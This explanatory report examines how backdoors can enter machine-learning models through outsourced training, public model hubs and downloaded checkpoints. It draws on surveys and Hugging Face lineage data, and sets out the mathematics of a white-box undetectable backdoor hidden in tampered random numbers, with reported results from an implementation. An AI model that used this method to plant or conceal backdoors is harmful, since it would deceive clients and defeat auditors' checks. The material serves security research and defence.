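# Outsourced training, public model hubs and pretrained checkpoints as settings for planted attacks

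## The parts of a training pipeline and the claim that defenders control them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine what it does. Engineers set the weights by training, in which a program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers. Anyone who can interfere with training may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the network behave as the attacker chose on certain inputs and normally on the rest. Cryptographers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of network, whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that no one else can detect with any efficient test.

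A common reply is that the proofs are correct but matter little in practice, because organisations with something to protect train their own models and train them honestly. An attacker could then attack only the finished model, and only through its inputs. Judging this reply requires knowing what goes into a model and who has access at each stage of building it.

### What goes into a model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that wants software to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank needs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The training data are past applications, each with the correct decision attached. Somebody then chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect, and writes or borrows code to train it. The program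 uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the data, usually in small batches.

The next step is optimisation. For each batch, the program measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The finished weights are saved to a file as a checkpoint, which others can load, run or train further on new data (fine-tuning). A checkpoint usually comes with files that describe the architecture, convert text into numbers or lay out a conversation in the format the model expects, and sometimes with program code.

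In symbols, training looks for weights

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $F_{\Theta}$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ is one of $S$ training examples, $z_i$ is its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. In practice nobody finds the exact minimum. Engineers settle for weights that are good enough, and two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights. A client who receives a trained model therefore has no correct answer to compare it with, which is a large part of what makes tampering hard to see.

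Each of these ingredients is a control point, a part of the pipeline that someone could tamper with. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists much the same points in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. An attacker might control some of the training data, the weights, or the source code, which NIST takes to include the random number generator and third-party libraries.

### Who holds each control point

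A firm controls a part of the training pipeline if it decides what goes into that part and can stop anyone else from changing it. How many parts it controls depends on how it gets its model.

| Control point | Trains in-house | Rents computers, runs its own code | Buys training as a service | Downloads a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Firm, except what it takes from outside | Firm, except what it takes from outside | Firm supplies it, provider can alter it | Publisher |
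| Architecture and code | Firm and the authors of its libraries | Firm and the authors of its libraries | Firm may specify them, provider runs them | Publisher |
| Random numbers | Firm | Firm, on the host's machine | Provider | Publisher |
| Optimisation | Firm | Firm, on the host's machine | Provider | Publisher, then the firm if it fine-tunes |
| Finished weights | Firm | Firm, on the host's disks | Provider until delivery | Publisher and hosting site until download |
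| Files shipped with them | Firm | Firm | Provider | Publisher |

Even firms that train in-house don't control every part of the pipeline. Few write their own training libraries, and many take data from the web. Some public datasets are just lists of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A firm that rents computers is in nearly the same position as one that owns them. The host could in principle access a customer's training job, but it would have to break in, whereas a training service is given the job by the customer.

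A client that buys training as a service chooses nearly everything about the run but does not watch it. According to *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the client gives the provider the training set, the training procedure, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how an employee of the provider could add backdoor examples to the training set and remove them once training is over. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) classes an attacker who is also the trainer as having full control, in which case the defender can only check the model at test time.

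Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish clients who need only computing power from clients who need expertise. A client who needs only computing power knows which algorithm should run and could in principle demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran it, though the proof would also have to cover the random numbers. If the provider also works out how to build the model, the client has no prescribed algorithm to check the work against.

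When a firm downloads a checkpoint, the publisher has controlled every part of the pipeline that produced it, and the model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and download models) has also held the files for a while. If the firm fine-tunes the checkpoint, it controls only that last stage of training. Real arrangements can also combine several settings. A firm might fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint on rented machines with scraped data, and NIST observes that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

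### A backdoor in a loan classifier

Suppose the bank outsources the training to a provider, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Snoogle. The classifier uses an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank tests it on applications it withheld from Snoogle and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved. It sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling applicants which details to change, such as the last few digits of the requested amount, to get the loan approved.

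The change to the input is the trigger. To work it out Snoogle needs a secret, the backdoor key. Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. **Backdoor** trains a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and outputs it together with a key $\mathsf{bk}$. **Activate** takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x),$$

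where $\gamma$ is a small bound on the size of the change and the outputs $+1$ and $-1$ stand for approval and refusal. The bank gets $\tilde{h}$ and Snoogle keeps $\mathsf{bk}$. Depending on the construction, the trigger is one fixed change that works for everybody or a different change for each applicant.

The bank's accuracy test misses this because it samples ordinary applications, which almost never carry a trigger. If one ordinary application in a billion carried a valid trigger, a test on 10,000 would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. Even then, the bank would see a single odd decision and take it for an ordinary mistake. A more suspicious bank could read the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this would not help for certain kinds of network.

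Honestly trained classifiers also go wrong on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly, called adversarial examples. A backdoor differs from this weakness in three ways. Using it requires a key, whereas anyone may be able to find adversarial examples. A defender can train a model to resist adversarial examples, but a dishonest trainer can still deliver a backdoored model that looks exactly as if it had gone through that training. The change to the input can also be far smaller. For inputs with $d$ features, Goldwasser and colleagues put it at about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for adversarial examples that arise naturally.

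The attacker has to act twice, once during training and once when the model is in use. With a model that handles loan applications, the second step is easy because anyone can apply. It could be the harder step if the model only processes a company's internal records.

### BadNets and its two scenarios

Goldwasser and colleagues mathematically formalized a concern that was already five years old. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had described both situations that later researchers argue about: a user pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained network and adapts it.

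Gu and colleagues consider a fairly careful user who pays someone else to train a model. She specifies the architecture, keeps a private validation set, and accepts the returned weights only if accuracy on that set reaches a target. The attacker may change the training in any way but may not change the architecture, which rules out adding a second network to detect the trigger. The weights of the prescribed network must therefore both classify ordinary images accurately and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training data.

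*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of such an attack's outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. In their main experiment, Gu and colleagues backdoored models that detected US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. An honestly trained model had an average clean accuracy of 90.0%, while the three backdoored models had 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. The backdoored models classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign, and a backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

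The averages make the attack look somewhat harder to notice than it was. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user with an honestly trained model for comparison would probably have noticed the drop, but someone who outsources training usually has no such model.

To test the download scenario, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic-sign model and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. This attack aimed only to cause errors, not to produce a particular wrong answer.

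| Swedish sign model built from | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| A backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| A backdoored US model with its trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

So the backdoor survived, in weakened form, and making it stronger cost clean accuracy.

Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular model repository, which held 39 models. They found that 22 were listed without a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. Another model did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. They suspected that the uploader had forgotten to update the code, so the mismatch was evidence that tampering could go unnoticed, not that it had happened. They had weaker evidence that outsourcing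 was popular. The price of a large Amazon machine hit its ceiling of $144 an hour just before a conference deadline in 2017, which suggests that many researchers were renting computers but not that they were having others train their models.

The scenarios are still in use, although the Model Zoo no longer is. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes among its realistic cases a victim who has clean data and has chosen an architecture, but lacks the computing power to train the model and hires the attacker to do it.

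### The honest-training assumption in two forms

The honest-training assumption is that no attacker has tampered with the pipeline that produced the defender's model, so attacks come only through inputs after deployment. The strong form applies this assumption to defenders in general, while the weak form applies it only to a defender who controls every part of the pipeline.

The weak form is close to true by definition, because holding a control point includes keeping others out. If a corrupt employee or a doctored library gets in, the firm did not hold that point. The weak form is therefore not very informative until someone works out how many defenders meet its condition. The strong form is an empirical claim that could be false.

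Much research on adversarial examples assumes that defenders control the training pipeline. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, work within what they call the established threat model, where the adversary cannot modify the training data, the training procedure or the weights. Choosing to study this problem is legitimate and doesn't imply anything about how firms get their models. *Mithridates* (2023) allows the attacker to control some of the training data but assumes that training happens in a trusted environment, either on the firm's premises or at a trusted third party.

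*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) comes closest to arguing for the strong form of the claim, in which every control point is closed to attackers. It argues that it is unreasonable to assume an attacker has access to the training process, since any such access would be "a catastrophic failure of operational security". It also argues that a training provider that plants backdoors is unrealistic, because outsourcing is rare and the provider would ruin its reputation. But it treats the data as open to attack, and its own defence is for firms that pool data from many contributors, some of them malicious. The full claim is a common reply to the proofs, and it is better to present it as that than to attribute it to this paper.

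There is a good case that defenders control the training pipeline. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues require a malicious trainer, or at least someone who can tamper with the random numbers, and their paper warns about classifiers from an untrusted party. A firm whose own staff train its models on its own machines may have no such party. NIST judges that poisoning attacks, its term for attacks during training, are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. The real cases it lists (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal) all involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them, and none had a corrupt trainer. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that academic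 work often assumes attackers have more access than they really would, although every type of attack they examined was possible somewhere in their sample.

The argument from reputation is weaker than it looks, because a provider loses its reputation only if a client catches it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise ties any consequences for a malicious provider to detection, so the provider risks little where the paper's proofs of undetectability apply. A company's reputation also does little to restrain an employee whom nobody can trace. NIST's remark about difficulty comes from its chapter on predictive models. In its chapter on generative AI, NIST notes that developers commonly build on third-party models and that attackers can exploit this by offering malicious ones.

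Most people who design backdoor defences do not assume that training is honest. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes defenders who train a model from those who receive a finished one, and assumes the attacker can poison the data even when the defender does the training. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% proposed methods for a defender who took no part in training. This figure reflects what researchers choose to study, and Abad and colleagues criticise that focus for neglecting the earlier stages, where defences can work better.

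Much then depends on how many firms control their own pipelines. Dawson and colleagues call outsourcing rare but give no figures. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes training as a service as increasingly common, and adds that only a few laboratories train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. A firm that builds on one of these models depends on someone else's pipeline even if it never hires a training service.

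## Surveys and repository data on who trains and supplies models

The evidence on how many firms control their own training pipeline comes from surveys in which practitioners describe their projects and from the records of model hubs. Both sources measure how often firms use models from pipelines they did not run. They do not measure tampering, since a model trained by a stranger may be sound.

### What practitioners reported in 2023

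Grosse and colleagues recruited their 271 participants between April and July 2023, through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and Slack groups for AI practitioners. Their earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found some real cases of poisoning but did not show how many firms gave attackers the access they would need. The new anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Just over half of the participants had models in production.

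| Answer | Share of the 271 participants |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune models from third parties | 48.1% |
| Use no third-party models | 24.3% |
| Outsiders cannot reach the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data and submit inputs to the model | 4.7% |
| Use open-source code to develop models | 88.8% |

The remaining quarter or so used third-party models unchanged, used them only during development, or skipped the question. Only the 24.3%, and any projects whose owners did not answer, could therefore meet the condition of the weak form of the honest-training assumption. Even that count is generous, because nearly everyone in the sample used open-source code and so shared control of the code with its authors.

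The 4.7% figure, about 13 people, is the one that matters for the classic data backdoor, which needs both kinds of access.

Grosse and colleagues found that each of the six attacks they studied was possible for some participants, but they judged academic threat models too generous to attackers, partly because researchers let the attacker alter so much data. Of 32 backdoor papers in a review that the survey drew on, 20 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Participants rarely took that share of their data from public sources, and most took either none or a great deal.

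This judgement gives less support to the honest-training assumption than it seems to, because it concerns outsiders who try to reach a firm's data. Someone who supplies a pretrained model does not need that access, as Grosse and colleagues themselves point out. A firm can keep its training data closed and still fine-tune a third-party model. At least 19.7% of participants must have done both, since 71.6% did the first and 48.1% did the second.

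Training data that outsiders cannot access may still contain tampered samples from public sources. Among participants who kept outsiders away from their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between the use of pretrained models and a participant's knowledge of security, the size of the company or its experience with AI. Because they ran 56 such tests, they set a strict threshold for significance and could have missed a modest link.

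The exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the participants were volunteers, and about three quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. People with several projects answered for only one, so the figures describe projects, not whole firms. The researchers also excluded anyone who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, which removed the people who rely most completely on someone else's training. Finally, participants could report only the access they knew about, so their answers would not reveal, for example, a corrupt employee at a provider whom they had no reason to suspect.

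The survey also predates much of the growth in large open models. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, such as a table of customer records. A firm can often train a model on such data from scratch, which is much harder with a large language model. The share of projects that start from someone else's weights may well have risen since participants answered in 2023.

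### Rented machines and delegated training

The 2023 survey does not distinguish firms that rent computers and run their own code from firms that hand the whole training job to a provider. Grosse and colleagues asked where participants trained their models (on-premise servers, cloud servers or a mix), but their paper does not report the answers.

The results would not have helped much anyway, because no question in the survey covered whether somebody else had carried out the training. A firm that runs its own script on a rented machine would tick "cloud-provided servers", and so would a firm that uploads its data to a training service and gets a finished model back.

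Some participants who said they used no third-party models could still have outsourced training. The questionnaire described third-party models as "not trained on your own data". If a contractor trains a model on the client's own data, as Snoogle does for the bank in the loan example, the client could truthfully answer that it uses none. Another 36.5% of participants said they developed models with proprietary solutions, which might mean a managed training service or just licensed software.

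Hub records have the same gap. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reports that 23.69% of them "use automated training" through Spaces, the site's service for hosting applications. The paper does not define this category, which could include both people who ran a standard tool under their own control and people who left everything to the host. Models that a provider trains privately for one client never appear on a hub.

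There is decent evidence on how often firms start from other people's checkpoints and very little on how often they buy training as a service. Dawson and colleagues' claim that outsourcing is rare could be right, but neither the survey nor the hub data can confirm or refute it.

### Models built from other models

Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name the parent model it was derived from. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees. They counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. In 40,922 cases the child also had a grandparent, and in 10,965 a great-grandparent. When they included other ways of deriving a model, such as merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), some chains ran to nearly 40 generations.

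One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives, only 18 of which came directly from IBM's model. Anyone who downloads one of the other 128 depends on IBM and at least one other uploader. A backdoor could enter at any step, but it would have to survive the later ones.

Derived models tend to have less documentation than their parent models. Hugging Face models often come with a model card, a page describing how the model was made and what it is for. Where both parent and child had a card, Laufer and colleagues found that the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of the derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A third of all models on the site had no card.

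The family trees include only the links that uploaders declared, and nobody checks the declarations. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, developed a way to test these links from the weights alone. The method compares two language models by describing the layers of each in terms of the words and word fragments that both use, then measuring the angle between the two descriptions. An angle near zero means that the models share weights, while unrelated models have an angle near $\pi/2$, or about 1.571.

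Ritch applied this to 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models were at an angle of 1.5706 from their listed parents, which is as far apart as unrelated models. One of the two may be a false alarm, because its name suggests it is half the size of its listed parent, and removing parts of a model can increase the angle even when the remaining weights are inherited. Several other models were close to their listed parent but much closer to a different model. Eight of these, all from one project, were labeled as derived from Qwen3-1.7B but almost exactly matched that model's base version.

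These look more like careless labelling than deception, and the method confirmed most of the 101 labels. However, the labels were not a random sample, and Ritch did not test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's origin. A correct label also doesn't show whether the parent model was honestly trained.

Upload counts are also a poor measure of use, because many uploaded models are hardly ever downloaded. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, they paid annotators to look up how each was made.

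Within this group, 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned from an existing model, 16% to models pretrained further on new data, and 4% to quantized versions. So at least two fifths of the downloads were of models that had been through a further stage of training or conversion. About 7% went to models that had been through two or more such stages. The shares could differ among less popular models, which the annotators did not examine.

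Download counts can also overstate use, because some software fetches a model automatically every time its developers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small and dated language model that the vLLM software downloads in this way although few people use it. To limit the distortion, they count only downloads within a year of a model's release in many of their analyses. Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once, copy it internally and serve it to millions of customers. No filter can fix this error. The records also don't show whether a bank or a student downloaded the model.

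### How concentrated the reliance is

If most firms built on the same few checkpoints, one corrupted training run could reach a large part of the industry. The family trees allow a rough calculation. Let $n_i$ be the number of fine-tuned models that name model $i$ as their parent. Laufer and colleagues counted 119,795,843 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same parent, so the chance that two randomly chosen fine-tuned models share a parent is

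$$\frac{\sum_i \binom{n_i}{2}}{\binom{191{,}072}{2}} = \frac{119{,}795{,}843}{18{,}254{,}159{,}056} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 1 in 150. That is what one would see if the fine-tuned models were spread evenly over 150 parents. Since the site holds 1.86 million models, this is strong concentration, but it is nowhere near dependence on two or three. The paper's count of trios with the same parent also sets limits on the largest parent. It must have between about 4,800 and 10,500 fine-tuned children, which is 2.5% to 5.5% of the total.

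The calculation understates how much depends on a single organisation. It counts only immediate parents, so it can miss a grandparent shared by two models with different parents. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same model as unrelated unless the uploader links them. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B therefore count as two families, although the same company trained both. An attacker inside that company might be able to access every model in the series.

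Downloads are similarly concentrated. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues studied closely, about 0.15% of those on the site, drew 49.6% of all downloads. Still, no single model had more than 2.9% when the researchers counted only downloads within a year of release.

The organisations behind the models have changed more than the overall pattern. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, as did standard measures of market concentration, which began to rise again in 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025.

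Companies of all kinds received 69.2% of downloads in the years up to 2022 and 37.0% in 2025. The share going to individual users who upload under their own accounts rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. This shift weakens the argument that suppliers would not risk their reputation by planting a backdoor, because an individual often has less reputation to lose than a large company and can just open another account.

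Longpre and colleagues also describe intermediaries that train no base models themselves but convert other developers' models into formats that run faster or need less memory. Three intermediaries, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads among the recently released models. A firm that downloads one of their files has to trust both the original developer and the intermediary. Comparing a quantized file's checksum with the original's would not reveal tampering by the intermediary, because quantization itself changes the weights.

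It has also become harder to find out what data a model was trained on. Models whose developers had named and published their training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in the years up to 2022, but under 40% by 2025. Without the training data, a recipient cannot repeat the training to check the result, even with enough computing power.

### Where flagged models end up

The family trees and download counts show the routes by which a bad checkpoint could spread. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe and searched for them in public code on GitHub, in the family trees and in applications hosted on Hugging Face.

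| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children |

Far more of the flagged models appeared in other people's code than in other people's fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning figure also depends heavily on YOLO11, an object-detection model that had 100 of the 419 children. Nguyen and colleagues, like Laufer and colleagues, could see only the parents that uploaders had declared, so the true number of children is probably higher.

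The scanner had also flagged 43 of the 419 children, about a tenth, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many inherit the problem. For one widely used flagged model, a sentiment classifier with 24 children, Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the children had never been scanned. Only four of them had moved to a safer file format.

The GitHub figure also needs care, because a program can name a model without ever loading it. The flagged model with the most mentions (976) was a dummy that Hugging Face publishes for automated testing.

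More importantly for the honest-training assumption, most of these warnings do not concern backdoors in weights. The scanner looks mainly for files that could run hidden code when opened and for suspicious operations built into a model's architecture. It does not detect poisoned training data. Nguyen and colleagues checked 289 of the flagged models against the code that used them, and the scanner had flagged none of those for a backdoor. The study therefore shows how far a model can spread after a public warning, but a backdoor that no scanner can detect would not prompt a warning.

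They also looked at what developers do before they load a flagged model. They extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files in 817 repositories, leaving out test files. Some programs checked whether the model was already on the machine, or which of several models to load. None of the patterns included verifying a checksum or signature to establish where the model had come from.

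## Proofs that tampered random numbers can hide a backdoor

A client who checks that a provider ran the right algorithm on the right data also needs to check the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of network, a provider that follows every instruction can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers alone, and that no efficient test of the finished weights will find it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, 2026) gave a related result for certain deep networks. Repeating the training would not expose either backdoor if the client reused the provider's random numbers, because the same numbers would produce the same model. The client would have to supply the numbers or verify where they came from.

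The proofs depend on precise definitions and cover less than a short summary suggests. The 2022 backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than its invisibility might imply.

### What "undetectable" means

In the loan example, the algorithm **Backdoor** produced the tampered classifier $\tilde h$. Calling its backdoor undetectable requires comparing **Backdoor** with an honest procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues call **Train**. **Train** takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$.

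Now suppose an auditor receives a classifier and must work out which procedure made it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient auditor $A$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where an output of 1 means that the auditor calls the model backdoored. The number $n$ is a security parameter, which the provider can raise as the inputs get larger. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The gap is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^{100}$ and every other such fraction.

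The strength of the guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if auditors who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even auditors with the full description of the model, including every weight, cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier by building in a check for a digital signature, but someone who read the weights might notice the check. Their backdoor based on random numbers is white-box undetectable, even if the auditor also has the training data.

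An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy, because measuring accuracy would then reveal it. It also cannot noticeably change the result of any other efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The proofs therefore matter more than an experiment in which a backdoor evades current defences.

The definition compares the backdoored model only with the output of one particular **Train**, so a proof for one training algorithm does not carry over to another. It also describes what happens as $n$ grows without specifying how large $n$ must be before detection becomes impractical. It therefore cannot by itself show that a backdoor in a given model with 64 inputs would be impractical for an auditor to detect.

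### How one key flips every feature

The white-box construction applies to Random Fourier Features, an algorithm that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a slower family of methods. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ features. For an input $x$ with $d$ numbers, the features and the final decision are

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big),\qquad h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

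Here $g_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from the normal distribution (the bell curve), and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying $g_i$ and $x$ entry by entry and adding the results. The offset $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$, so the lists $g_i$, which form the rows of the first layer, stay exactly as the random number generator produced them.

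A dishonest provider picks a secret key $\mathsf{bk}$, a list of $d$ numbers, the same length as the input. It then draws the rows from a different distribution. Each row still looks like a list of normally distributed random numbers, but its inner product with the key, $\langle g_i,\mathsf{bk}\rangle$, is almost exactly a whole number plus one half, such as 2.5 or −1.5. The provider does the rest of the training as the client specified.

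To activate the backdoor, the provider adds the key to the input. This shifts the quantity in the inner brackets, the feature's phase, by the half-integer. A cosine feature returns to the same value when its phase moves by a whole number, and it changes sign when its phase moves by a whole number plus one half:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x+\mathsf{bk}\rangle+b)\big)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)+\pi(2k+1)\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\big).$$

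Take a feature with phase 0.10. Its value is $\cos(36^\circ)=0.809$. If the key shifts the phase by 2.5, the new phase is 2.60 and the value becomes −0.809. A tiny loan classifier with two features would behave like this:

| Weight | Phase | Value | Shift from the key | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 2.5 | −0.809 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.309 | −1.5 | 0.309 |

The weighted sum is −0.833 before the shift, which means refusal, and +0.833 after it, which means approval. The shifts differ between features, but every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, whatever the weights are. The provider therefore does not need to tamper with the training of the weights, so training them to resist adversarial examples does not protect against the backdoor.

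The products are only close to half-integers, so each feature is slightly off. These errors could add up and prevent a flip if the original sum was very close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps every valid input some minimum distance from the boundary, and they make the products precise enough for that distance.

The backdoor has two practical drawbacks for the attacker. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A customer of Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" service could do this and start a rival service. The altered input must also make sense, but the construction adds fractional amounts to a random selection of the input's entries. This may be harmless in an image but could give a loan applicant an impossible age.

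### Why the tampered rows look random

The disguise relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. Someone picks a secret direction $s$ in a space of $n$ dimensions. They draw a list $y$ of normal random numbers, measure how far it extends in the secret direction, multiply by a known number $\gamma$, add a small error $e$, and keep only the part after the decimal point:

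$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

After repeating this many times, they publish all the pairs $(y,z)$. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

If they also published the whole number, ordinary regression would find the secret direction. Without it, the results 7.52, 2.52 and −3.48 all become 0.52, and a reader can't tell which values of $y$ belong together. The small error also matters, because Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the version without it.

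To produce rows for the network, the provider keeps only lists $y$ for which $z$ is close to one half. Plotted as points, these lists lie in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to the secret direction, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction can look along the layers and see stripes. From almost any other angle, the points look like the round cloud that untampered random numbers would form. The backdoor key is the secret direction, scaled so that the layers fall on half-integers.

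Bruna and colleagues proved that finding the pattern is hard if certain lattice problems are hard, though nobody has proved that they are. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. When $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$ and the error is not too small, an efficient method for telling the pairs from random ones would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating these lattice problems. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, connected the problem of finding the pattern directly to ordinary Learning With Errors, on which much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies. Their result also covers secrets with only a few non-zero entries, such as the backdoor key.

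If honest and layered random vectors are hard to tell apart, so are the honest and backdoored networks built from them. Suppose an auditor could recognise backdoored networks. Anyone given a batch of vectors of unknown type could use them as a first layer, train the last layer in the normal way and show the result to the auditor. The auditor's answer would reveal which type the vectors were, which is supposed to be hard. This works because the honest and dishonest procedures are identical after the vectors have been drawn.

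In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the key changes $d^{1/c}$ of the $d$ input entries, where $c$ is a whole number that the provider chooses. With 10,000 entries, the key changes 100 of them if $c=2$ and 10 if $c=4$. With a larger $c$, the key changes fewer entries, but the hidden pattern is easier to find because it occupies fewer dimensions. With $c=4$, an auditor who guessed which 10 entries the key changes would face a ten-dimensional problem.

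The proof covers a narrow class of networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box framework, which includes a similar construction based on a problem called sparse PCA, applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor can be made to survive further training by the client that changes the first layer.

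### An implementation in ordinary Python

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues published working code for the construction in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work. The 2022 paper had given algorithms and proofs but no code, so it was unclear whether an attacker would need specialist cryptographic software.

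In their main test, the model had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 of the inputs. They trained a backdoored model and a clean one on 6,000 examples.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 0.688 |
| Clean accuracy, clean model | 0.684 |
| Predictions flipped by the real key | 0.869 |
| Predictions flipped by a random false key | 0.489 |

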